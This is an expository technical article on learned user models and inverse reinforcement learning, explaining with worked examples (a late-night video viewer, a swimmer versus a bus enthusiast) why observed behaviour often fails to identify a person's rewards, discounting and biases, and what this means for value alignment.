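# Learned user models tested in simulation: identifiability, generalisation to real users, and what follows for value alignment

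## What is a learned user model, and why test it on simulated users?

A user model predicts or explains a person's behaviour, such as which video they play next, which road they take home or which of two chatbot answers they prefer. In a learned user model, a program adjusts the model until it fits records of what people did. Some learned models only predict behaviour. The ones discussed here are also used to infer what the person wants. They combine a reward function, which scores situations and actions by how much the person wants them (economists call this utility), with an account of how the person gets from wants to choices. In machine learning, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

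*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a very large application in Google Maps. The project learned travellers' trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Engineers can measure a gain like that, but it is much harder to check whether the model's 360 million parameters match what the travellers care about, because nobody has a separate record of it. So researchers test such methods on simulated users, which are programs whose reward function the researcher has set and can look up afterwards.

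Econometricians took up the problem in the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and machine learning researchers reached it separately more than a decade later. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) traces a dynamic version back to Sargent's 1978 work on labour demand. Economists wanted to predict how people would respond to a policy without close precedent, such as a cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars. Machine learning researchers wanted to train robots on tasks like cleaning a table, where nobody could write down the right reward. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields ended up with nearly the same formulas.

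### The late-night viewer

Someone lies in bed at one in the morning, watching one short video after another, and eventually puts the phone down. They may have kept watching because they value the videos or because they failed to stop.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. The paper models a video viewer with two probabilities. After each video, the viewer on reflection still wants more with probability q; otherwise they have had enough and get no further value from the session. But with probability p, the video triggers an impulse and the viewer goes straight to the next one without reflecting.

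In an invented example, a keen viewer has no impulses (p = 0) and wants another video three times out of four (q = 0.75), so their sessions last four videos on average. A stuck viewer has nearly always had enough after one video (q close to 0), but impulse makes them continue three times out of four (p = 0.75). Their sessions also last four videos on average, with practically the same distribution of lengths. This assumes that the stuck viewer's first video is good enough to make opening the app worthwhile. A platform that looks only at session length cannot tell the two viewers apart. Lengthening sessions may please the keen viewer but will waste more of the stuck viewer's time.

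Regulators face the same question. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that TikTok disregarded indicators of compulsive use, including the time minors spend on the app at night. TikTok told Euronews (2026) that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, reports further preliminary findings in July and November. Treating night-time viewing as a sign of compulsion already requires a rough user model, because it means inferring from what people do whether they wanted to do it.

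*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimates that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. The estimate doesn't come from viewing logs alone. It also uses a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults, which the three economists also describe in a brief for the Brookings Institution. People who could set limits on their future screen time cut their use substantially, which a keen viewer would have no reason to do. Getting from that result to the 31 percent figure still depends on the economists' model of habit and self-control.

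### From wants to choices

In the standard vocabulary, a *state* is the situation in which the user makes a choice. For example, it is one in the morning, a video has just ended, and the user's alarm is set for seven. An *action* is something the user can do in that state, in this case watch another video or stop. A *policy* gives the probability that the user takes each action in each state, so it describes their behaviour completely but not their motives.

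*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term *planner* for a procedure that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. The keen viewer and the stuck viewer have different reward functions and different planners, which combine to produce almost the same observable behaviour.

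Planners that look ahead need a way to count later consequences. That is the job of Q(s,a), the total value of taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on:

Q(s,a) = reward now + discount factor × expected value of the state that follows

The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose another video is worth 4 to the viewer tonight, and the tiredness it causes tomorrow is worth −0.9 after discounting. Then Q(watch) is 3.1. If Q(stop), the value of going to sleep, is 2.0, a perfectly rational viewer would watch every time.

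Real people are less consistent than that, and the usual way to allow for it is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely but never certain:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a) / temperature)

To turn these quantities into probabilities, divide each by their sum. At a temperature of 1, watching gets exp(3.1), about 22.2, and stopping gets exp(2.0), about 7.4, so the viewer watches another video 75 percent of the time. Near a temperature of zero they would always take the better action. At a very high temperature they might as well toss a coin. (Many papers use a rationality coefficient β instead, which multiplies Q. It is one divided by the temperature, so a high β means a consistent person.)

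The formula has two different justifications. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) starts from a person who settles for a good enough result, and shows that the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds no further assumption about how they choose. Rawat and Rust set out the econometric derivation, in which the person always chooses the best action, but which action is best depends partly on passing circumstances the observer cannot see. On that account, the viewer stops on some nights for a good reason, perhaps because a partner is trying to sleep, and not by mistake. Both derivations give the same probabilities, so a fitted temperature does not show whether someone is careless or has reasons the observer cannot see.

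According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), Boltzmann rationality is the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train chatbots on people's choices between answers. But it is only one of many planners, and it does not describe the stuck viewer, whose lapses are all in the same direction.

### The generate-and-fit test

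The basic test of a learned user model has four steps.

1. The researcher chooses the true parameters, for instance Q(watch) = 3.1, Q(stop) = 2.0 and a temperature of 1.
2. A program called the generator uses them to produce behaviour, say 1,000 choices between watching and stopping.
3. The fitting method receives the choices but not the parameters, and searches for the values that make those choices most probable.
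4. The researcher compares the estimates with the values from step 1.

In this small example, choices can reveal only the gap between the two Q values, which is 1.1. If the fitting method fixes the temperature at 1, its estimate of that gap will fall between roughly 0.96 and 1.24 in about 95% of runs.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) applies the test to taste in pictures. The researchers built one simulated user from the phrase "An image with warm colors depicting bright sunshine", which a program turned into a list of numbers representing the user's preferences. They scored their method by how close the learned list came to the true one and by how often it wrongly predicted the simulated user's choice between new options. Keeping the two scores separate is useful because the wrong numbers can still produce good predictions.

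Step 4 is impossible with a real person because nobody knows the true parameters, including that person. If we ask them, their answer is more behaviour, which needs its own model. There may also be no true parameters of the assumed kind. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the chip-eater could be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, and they choose to treat the long-run, reflective set as the real one. That choice is reasonable, but it could not be derived from any amount of data on chip-eating.

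Researchers can get a partial ground truth from human participants by assigning them a reward function. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught participants a delivery game that paid $50 for reaching the destination, deducted $50 for hitting a sheep, and attached small sums to road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. The participants then said which of two short stretches of driving they preferred. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people and a true reward function to compare them against. But they knew that function only because they had supplied it. They still did not know how participants turned it into preferences, and the study did not address what participants wanted outside the game.

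### Three questions behind one score

Success in the test can mean several things. One is *identification*, which means that unlimited data of this kind would determine the model's parameters. The two viewers' session lengths don't determine the parameters, or determine them so weakly that a million more nights of data would hardly help. Identification depends on the model and the type of data, so a better fitting method can't solve this problem.

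*Estimation* concerns the data actually available. Suppose the gap of 1.1 is identifiable because the temperature is known. The estimate is usually close with 1,000 choices, but with 20 it could easily fall anywhere from 0.1 to 2.1, which covers both a viewer who barely cares and one who is very keen. More data or a better method can fix this.

Another question is *transfer*, or whether the result holds for other people and other settings. If the app stops playing the next video automatically, a keen viewer will tap the screen and carry on, while a stuck viewer may well put the phone down. A model that fitted both perfectly under autoplay can be badly wrong about one of them once autoplay is off.

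Knox and colleagues take up all three questions. They compare two accounts of how people judge a stretch of driving: by the rewards collected along it, or by how far it falls short of the best possible driving (its regret). They first prove that unlimited preferences based on regret determine which policies are best, whereas preferences based on collected rewards may not. In 100 simulated tasks, they then used each account to generate limited training data and to learn from that data, and the regret account did better at every amount of data. It also better predicted what the 50 people in the delivery game preferred, with an average error score of 0.57 against 0.62, where blind guessing gets 0.69. The improvement is real but modest. Each account was true of its own simulated data by construction, but neither was guaranteed to be true of the people.

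*A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), a study of travel behaviour, generated 100 synthetic datasets from known parameters, then estimated those parameters from the data. It treats successful recovery as evidence that the model is identifiable and the fitting procedure correctly implemented, which is fair. It also treats recovery as evidence that the model's psychological assumptions hold for real data. This does not follow, because the researchers programmed the synthetic travellers to obey those assumptions, whether or not real travellers do.

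*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) shows how large the drop from simulated to real users can be. The paper fitted a small add-on to a language model for each user and reported positive results with synthetic personas. When the same method was used to predict the star ratings in 50 real users' product reviews, it scored 28 percentage points below always guessing five stars. Part of the shortfall could be due to a shortage of data, because each real user supplied only five reviews for fitting.

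### Doubling the rewards and the temperature

The Boltzmann formula alone is enough to show the simplest failure of identification. Q adds up rewards, so doubling every reward doubles every Q. The example below applies this doubling to the late-night viewer.

| Change | Q(watch) | Q(stop) | Temperature | Chance of watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1 | 75% |
| Rewards doubled | 6.2 | 4.0 | 1 | 90% |
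| Temperature doubled | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2 | 63% |
| Both doubled | 6.2 | 4.0 | 2 | 75% |

Either change alone alters behaviour, but together they cancel exactly in every state, because the formula depends only on the ratio of Q to temperature. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) gives the general version for competitive games, in which multiplying the rewards and the temperature by the same positive number leaves behaviour unchanged. Behaviour alone therefore can't distinguish a steady person with little at stake from an erratic person with a lot at stake.

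A generate-and-fit test can miss this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the commonly used form of the model sets the rationality coefficient to 1, which means a temperature of 1. Suppose a fitting method does this and the true user is the one in the table's last row. The method will report a gap of 1.1 between watching and stopping when the true gap is 2.2, yet it will still get every choice probability right. If the researcher also runs the generator at a temperature of 1, as easily happens when the same code generates the choices and fits the model, the estimate will match the truth. The method will then appear to have recovered the scale, even though it never learned the scale from the choices.

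Virk and colleagues remove the ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the rewards in advance, and they show that even a wrong guess at that size leaves the relative importance of the features intact. This is enough to rank videos for one viewer, but not to decide which of two people sharing a television cares more about what is on.

Separating rewards from temperature requires information that the choices don't contain. The survey calls this a calibration reward function, meaning a reward that the researcher already knows. Suppose somebody pays the viewer to stop, and the payment is worth exactly 1 on the reward scale, so Q(stop) rises by 1. The viewer in the table's first row now watches 52 percent of the time and the one in the last row 65 percent, so the researcher can tell them apart. But the researcher has to know what the payment is worth to this particular person, which is itself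 part of that person's reward function.

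## When does behaviour determine a user's reward?

Behaviour can fail to determine a user's reward even when a researcher knows everything else about the user. Suppose the researcher knows that the user chooses by the Boltzmann formula at a temperature of 1, where each action leads, and how heavily the user discounts the future. Even if the researcher has also watched long enough to learn the exact probability of every action in every state, which nobody knows for a real user, they still can't determine the reward.

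### Choices reveal only differences

The Boltzmann formula divides exp(Q(s,a)) by a sum over all the actions open to the person in state s. That sum is the same for every action, so it cancels out of the ratio between two probabilities. Taking logarithms leaves

log( π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

where π is the person's policy. The late-night viewer's odds of watching another video are three to one. The logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, which is the gap between Q(watch) = 3.1 and Q(stop) = 2.0. It is also the gap between 103.1 and 102.0. Choices show how far apart the Q values in a state are, but they leave the overall level in that state open.

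We can infer even the size of the gap only because the viewer is inconsistent. If they watched every time, we would know that they preferred watching, but not by how much. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that a constant reward always fits the behaviour of a perfectly consistent chooser, because it makes every action equally good.

### The swimmer and the bus enthusiast

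The missing levels matter because Q adds what the person gets now to what they expect later. In an invented example, someone spends Friday evening either at home, which is worth 0, or taking the bus to the swimming pool and having a swim, after which the evening is over. They go 73 percent of the time. The logarithm of those odds is 1, so Q(go) = 1. The discount factor β is 0.9 per step.

The person may be a swimmer who finds the bus ride a chore (worth −8) and enjoys the swim (worth 10), so Q(go) = −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1. Or they may be a bus enthusiast who enjoys the ride (worth 1) and doesn't care about swimming (worth 0), so Q(go) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The researcher could not tell the two apart, however many Friday evenings they observed.

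Now the pool starts closing without warning on half of all evenings, so that the person often rides there and straight back.

| | Bus ride | Swim | Chance of going, pool always open | Chance of going, pool open half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | −8 | 10 | 73% | 3% |
| Bus enthusiast | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |

Both rewards belong to a family that anyone can write down. Choose a function h that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

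r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the state that follows and E is the average over where the action may lead. To see that behaviour stays the same, suppose that the change lowers the value of being in each state, V(s), by h(s). Then the new Q is

r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s) + β E[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s,a) − h(s)

The two terms in h(s′) cancel, so the Q-value of every action in state s falls by h(s). The differences between actions are therefore unchanged, and so are the choices. The value of the state also falls by h(s), as assumed.

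In the example, h is 0 at home and 10 at the pool. "Go" gains 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, which turns the swimmer's −8 into the enthusiast's 1. The swim loses 10, which turns 10 into 0. Discounted by 0.9, that later loss cancels the gain of 9, so behaviour stays the same. If the pool is open only half the time, the gain that would leave behaviour unchanged falls to 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. A researcher who stored the old reward, with its gain of 9, therefore overvalues "go" by 4.5, which accounts for the whole difference between 3 percent and 73 percent.

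The error comes from attaching the 9 to the ride. If the researcher had attached it to getting into the water, the person would receive it only on evenings when the pool was open, and the prediction would have been correct. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who called this transformation reward shaping, proved that shaping tied to the state actually reached preserves the best policies in every environment. The researcher can't determine from the original data where to attach the 9, because every ride in those data ended in the water.

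No reward outside this family fits the behaviour, and counting suggests why. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state, and h has exactly n values. Cao and colleagues prove the full result, which is that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with the same finding in 2002.

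A perfect fit to behaviour is weak evidence that a reward is the right one. Rawat and Rust note that one member of the family, r(s,a) = log π(a|s), always fits. It describes a person who likes each action exactly as much as they tend to do it and gains nothing by looking ahead. A program that returned this reward would only have learned the person's habits and relabelled them as a reward.

### Fixing one reward in each state

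Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. These n known rewards make up for the n missing numbers. The method goes back to Hotz and Miller (1993), and Kang sets out the steps.

To apply them to the example, suppose the person can also leave the pool without swimming, and does so about once in 22,000 visits. The researcher assumes that staying at home and leaving without swimming are both worth 0.

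1. When an action is worth 0 and ends the evening, its Q is 0, and the value of the state is minus the logarithm of that action's probability. This gives 10 for the pool and 1.31 for home.
2. Adding the logarithm of an action's probability to the value of its state gives its Q. For "go", this is 1.31 + log 0.73, or 1.
3. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the reward. For the bus ride, this is 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. The swim comes out at 10.

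The researcher has inferred the swimmer's reward. But a person who doesn't care about swimming and hates to waste a trip, so that leaving is worth −10, would behave in exactly the same way. From that person's behaviour, the same three steps would wrongly infer the swimmer's reward again.

Kang calls the assumption a normalisation because it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because a wrong choice can make predictions wrong even when the model fits the data perfectly. Both are right, but about different uses of the model. The assumption is harmless when the model only describes Fridays as they are. Predicting what happens when the pool closes, or saying what the person enjoys, requires separate evidence that the assumption is true of that person.

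Such evidence can be hard to find. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues (2026) set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. This assumes that quitting after a dull chapter feels the same to a reader as quitting on a cliffhanger.

### Assuming a formula for the reward

Another remedy is to assume that all the rewards can be calculated from a few numbers. Suppose each minute on the bus lowers the person's reward by a fixed amount. The pool in the example is 20 minutes away. When the person stays with a friend who lives 10 minutes from it, they go 99.3 percent of the time, which makes Q(go) equal to 5. Shortening the ride by 10 minutes raised Q(go) by 4, so each minute lowers the reward by 0.4, the full ride lowers it by 8, and the swim must be worth 10.

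This works only if the formula is right. If the person also enjoys getting out of the house, by the same amount however long the ride, the calculation counts that pleasure as part of the swim's value. Formulas with few parameters are attractive because they give definite answers, but they do so by leaving out other possible reasons for the behaviour.

Machine learning researchers often assume that rewards depend only on where the person is, not on what they do. This rules out any penalty for the bus ride itself, since someone about to leave home is in the same place as someone about to stay in. Under this assumption, the estimated value of the swim on the original Fridays would be 1.1 instead of 10. Kang examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that relies on this restriction to separate reward from shaping. The separation also requires actions whose results are certain,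 enough connections between states, and training that reaches an exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns.

The data can sometimes show that this restriction is false. Cao and colleagues derive equations that have a solution only if some reward that meets the restriction fits the behaviour. The equations have no solution when a visit to the pool can end in two ways, swimming or leaving. Both start in the same place and lead to the same place, so a reward based only on places can't explain why the person nearly always swims.

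### Watching the same person in two environments

The pool closures that made the researcher's prediction fail also supply the missing information. If x is the value of the bus ride and w is the value of the swim, Fridays with the pool always open give x + 0.9w = 1, and Fridays with the pool open half the time give x + 0.45w = −3.5. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w = 10, so x = −8.

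Cao and colleagues prove this in general. If one reward function drives behaviour in two environments, and actions lead to sufficiently different places in the two, the reward is unique up to adding the same constant everywhere. The state values in the two environments are 2n unknowns, and comparing behaviour gives nk equations, one for each action in each state. The environments are different enough when these equations leave only the harmless constant undetermined. If no reward fits both environments, the researcher learns that some assumption is false.

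Environments that differ only slightly satisfy the theorem but are of little practical use. If the pool had closed on only 5 percent of evenings, the researcher would still solve two equations in two unknowns, but an error of 0.1 in the measured change in Q would shift the estimated value of the swim by 2.2. With the pool closed on half of evenings, the same error shifts the estimate by 0.22.

The theorem also requires that the reward stay the same when the environment changes, and that the person know about the change. A swimmer who hasn't yet noticed the closures would keep going 73 percent of the time, just like a bus enthusiast. Economists call the assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities *rational expectations*, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one.

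### When a deadline is enough

A deadline can replace a second environment as a way to identify a user's reward. At the last step before the deadline, the user's choices depend only on immediate reward, so they reveal how it differs between actions. Earlier choices also depend on future reward, so comparing them with the last ones shows what later states are worth. Kim and colleagues (2021) worked out which environments make this possible when the result of every action is certain. Cao and colleagues restate their result and extend it to actions with uncertain results.

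For behaviour to determine a user's reward, the user must be able to reach every state, and their movements between states must not follow a fixed rhythm. For example, an imaginary sailor always spends one week ashore and the next at sea. The sailor can choose what to do each week but can't change the schedule. Suppose the reward for every week ashore rises by 9 and the reward for every week at sea falls by 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, each loss at sea cancels the gain from the week ashore before it, whatever the sailor does, so no record of the sailor's choices can show whether they prefer land or sea.

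An option to stay ashore for another week would break the regular cycle. If the person can remain in the starting state and reach every other state within d steps, then watching them face a deadline d + 1 steps away is enough. Routes of different lengths back to the start can also work. In a three-state example from Cao and colleagues, the routes take two and three steps, and a horizon of seven steps is enough.

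Like the two-environment theorem, this assumes that the reward itself doesn't change as time runs out. That assumption would fail for someone who enjoys the last night of a holiday more because it is the last.

### How patient is the user?

So far the researcher has known the discount factor. If they don't, the two equations from the pool give only the discount factor multiplied by the value of the swim, which is 9. A patient person with a discount factor of 0.9 who values the swim at 10 therefore behaves the same as an impatient person with a discount factor of 0.5 who values it at 18, whether or not the pool keeps closing.

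Changing the delay separates them. If swimmers have to queue for one step, Q(go) falls to 0.1 for the patient person and to −3.5 for the impatient one. But this works only if queuing isn't unpleasant in itself, which is another assumption about rewards. Rawat and Rust report that economists often simply assume a discount factor. They also cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord (2020) that certain restrictions on rewards make the discount factor identifiable under rational expectations.

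Observing several people who have the same reward but differ in patience can also help identify that reward. Two people can be enough if the researcher knows their discount factors, by the theorem of Cao and colleagues. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies the harder case in which the discount factors are unknown. In a toy environment with two simulated experts, the researchers tried discount factors between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. For every pair of discount factors, they found a reward function that reproduced both experts' behaviour, but about 40 percent of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks. With the full set of experts in each test environment, only the true discount factors could reproduce the behaviour.

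People may not have a constant discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes them better. In a simple version, a reward t days away is worth its size divided by 1 + t. Someone who discounts like this prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow, because 15 tomorrow is worth only 7.5. But they prefer 15 in 31 days to 10 in 30 days, and no constant discount factor produces both choices.

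Knowing the right discounting rule would not make the reward unique. Reward shaping relies on a cancellation that requires each step to discount the future by the same factor, so under hyperbolic discounting the equivalent rewards form a different family. But as long as the person behaves the same way whenever they are in the same state, their behaviour still gives only n(k − 1) numbers to determine nk rewards.

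### Asking people to compare

A researcher can show people two short stretches of behaviour and ask which they prefer, instead of watching what they do. Whether the answers determine the reward depends on how people judge the stretches. Knox and colleagues give three cases in which the answers don't determine the reward if people judge by the rewards collected in each stretch.

In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either −10 or a prize, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who judges by rewards collected, and never makes a mistake, ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so their answers don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges decisions by regret would prefer both risky outcomes, even the loss, to playing safe if the prize were 11,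 and would prefer playing safe to either if it were 9.

The second case concerns tasks that can end early. Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't affect comparisons between stretches of equal length, but it can change which behaviour is best. An agent that loses 1 per step hurries to the goal, while one that gains 1 per step avoids it forever. In the third case, each stretch is a single step, so the answers contain no information about the discount factor. Knox and colleagues say that the best-known work on fine-tuning language models with human preferences uses single-step stretches.

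Their proof that regret avoids these problems guarantees only that the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one in the environment where people gave their answers. The two rewards can still differ. Reward shaping, for example, leaves regret unchanged because it lowers the value of a state and the Q of every action in it by the same amount. If the swimmer and the bus enthusiast compare a clip of the bus ride with a clip of an evening at home and judge by regret, both usually choose the bus, since taking it was the right decision. If they judge by the reward in the clip, the swimmer chooses the evening at home, which reveals that their rewards differ.

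If people judge by rewards collected and their answers contain some noise, the answers reveal how rewards differ from one another. A researcher needs those differences when the environment changes, but the answers can fail to reveal a constant that matters. If people judge by regret, their answers reveal what to do in the current environment but not the rewards that make it the right thing to do. In the delivery game described earlier, the regret model predicted people's answers better. That is useful for learning to drive the van on the same map, but less useful for learning what the person would want on a different one.

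### When the whole family agrees

Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour, so a researcher making them doesn't need to know which reward is the true one. Rawat and Rust cite proofs of this by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and, more recently, by van der Laan and colleagues.

Suppose the council pays people to take the bus, and the payment is worth 2. Q(go) rises from 1 to 3 for both the swimmer and the bus enthusiast, and each now goes 95 percent of the time. Every member of the family gives the same result, because adding a known amount to a reward, without changing where actions lead, leaves any two members differing by the same shaping terms as before.

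Now suppose a new bus lane halves both the length of the ride and its value to the passenger. The swimmer's ride is worth −4 instead of −8, so they go 99 percent of the time. The enthusiast gets half as much enjoyment from the ride, so they go 62 percent of the time. The rewards in the family now predict different behaviour because the bus lane multiplies an unknown quantity instead of adding a known one.

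Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction by purpose. Someone who wants to imitate a person's behaviour doesn't need the true reward, as long as the inferred one helps them imitate, but someone who wants to understand the person's preferences does. For example, a friend wondering whether to buy this person a season ticket for the pool needs to know the very number that differs across the family of rewards.

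### Choosing where to watch

If different environments reveal different parts of the reward, the choice of environment affects how much a researcher can learn. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which the learner repeatedly chooses an environment from a fixed list and watches an expert act in it. The learner starts by going through the list in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it picks the environment that should add the most information about the parts that are still uncertain.

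They prove that, after this warm-up, the loss from relying on the learned reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, even in the worst environment on the list. The rate depends on how many independent parts the reward has, not on how many environments there are. For an environment outside the list, there may be a further error that more demonstrations can't remove, if behaviour there depends on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. In the example, the researcher could watch any number of pools that never close and still not know what the bus ride is worth.

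In one experiment, the list held 100 random mazes of 49 squares each, and a simulated expert sought three goals of different value. Choosing mazes by expected information from the start achieved as much with 20 demonstrations as going through the list in order did with 100. The version with a warm-up, to which the proofs apply, caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

Another experiment used sets of ten randomly generated environments and tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new ones. When the ten were about equally different from one another, observing behaviour in a single environment gave a worst-case loss of 0.18. Going through all ten in turn reduced the loss to 0.032, and choosing environments actively reduced it only slightly further, to 0.029. When some of the ten were much more alike than others, the losses were 0.24, 0.20 and 0.13, so most of the reduction came from active choice.

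The experts in these experiments were programs that followed the Boltzmann formula at a temperature the learner knew. They behaved optimally in each new environment from the first step. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A simulated expert shut in an open area wanders evenly, which shows that the squares it can reach are equally good. A person in the same maze might look for a gap in the wall or stop moving.

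## Can a user's biases and values be told apart?

The researcher could infer the swimmer's reward only by assuming that the swimmer chose by the Boltzmann formula. Econometrics and inverse reinforcement learning rely on similar assumptions. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers in both fields assume that people maximise their expected reward, given what they believe, and then infer that reward. But real people can also be impulsive, mistaken or stubborn. A researcher who allows for that has to infer both the planner and the reward from the same behaviour.

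### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the researcher knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every possible situation, so there is nothing left to observe. They prove that even then, any reward function can explain the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour.

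They list three such "degenerate" explanations, which fit everything and explain nothing. The table applies them to a late-night viewer.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does what the viewer does | 0 for everything | They want nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the viewer does, 0 for anything else | They want exactly what they do |
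| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the viewer does, 0 for anything else | They always do what they like least |

Watching the viewer in more environments doesn't help distinguish the explanations in this table, because each one already accounts for everything the viewer would do in any environment. When the planner is known, a second environment can help, for example by separating the swimmer from the bus enthusiast.

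An assistant built to help the viewer can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss. The viewer's behaviour can't rule that reward function out.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

A preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) does not rule out these absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and the absurd explanations are very simple by this measure.

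If a planner and reward explain the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces it. The shortest program for the behaviour is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any explanation of it. Adding a few lines to a program for the behaviour turns it into any of the explanations in the table, so the degenerate explanations are about as short as an explanation can be.

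Similarly, a researcher can take the explanation they believe in, reverse the sign of the reward, and make the planner treat every reward as its opposite. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. For example, a parent who looks after their children well might love them and act on that love, or hate them but consistently act against that hatred.

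The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is written "0" and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, like reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, have short programs. This requirement is sensible, but they rely on intuition to decide how short is short enough.

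A larger gap in the argument is that the proofs don't show that the intended explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, only that the degenerate ones are close to the shortest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proof, that the intended explanation is longer because a full account of a person's biases needs a great deal of detail. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended explanation would have to include the size of every such effect.

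They could be wrong about this. If the brain computes behaviour from something like a reward and a planner, the shortest description of the behaviour might do the same, and simplicity would then favour the intended explanation over the ones in the table. But the intended explanation would still be only a couple of minus signs shorter than its reversed version, and a slightly different programming language could cancel that advantage.

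Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. The degenerate explanations still count as simple when a program's running time is measured as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules out the three degenerate explanations in the table, but not a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

### What people assume about each other

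People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. For example, people who see a parent caring for their children assume that the parent loves them, although the same behaviour would fit a parent who hates them and is bad at acting on it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone.

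In the blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong (2017) asks why we regard the effect of an irrelevant number on the prices people will pay as a bias (anchoring) and not as an odd preference. Someone might enjoy paying more for chocolate when their social security number ends in 90. We call it a bias because we assume that nobody's enjoyment of chocolate depends on their social security number. That assumption is surely right, but we couldn't infer it from the sales figures.

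Shared assumptions are a good reply to the theorem because they eliminate every explanation in the table, but more than one other explanation remains. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky (1974) on the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also change what people say about their own values.

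The keen viewer and the stuck viewer fall within this area of disagreement. Both are ordinary descriptions of a person, so the assumptions everyone shares don't rule out either one. A researcher can add an assumption that rules one out, but has to defend it as a judgement about what people want rather than as a finding.

### Would it help to look inside?

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the way a person reaches a decision may reveal more than the decision itself. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is playing as if his were even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. The call is the same either way, but an observer who could see the calculation behind it could tell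 which motive she had, provided they knew what each part of the calculation stood for.

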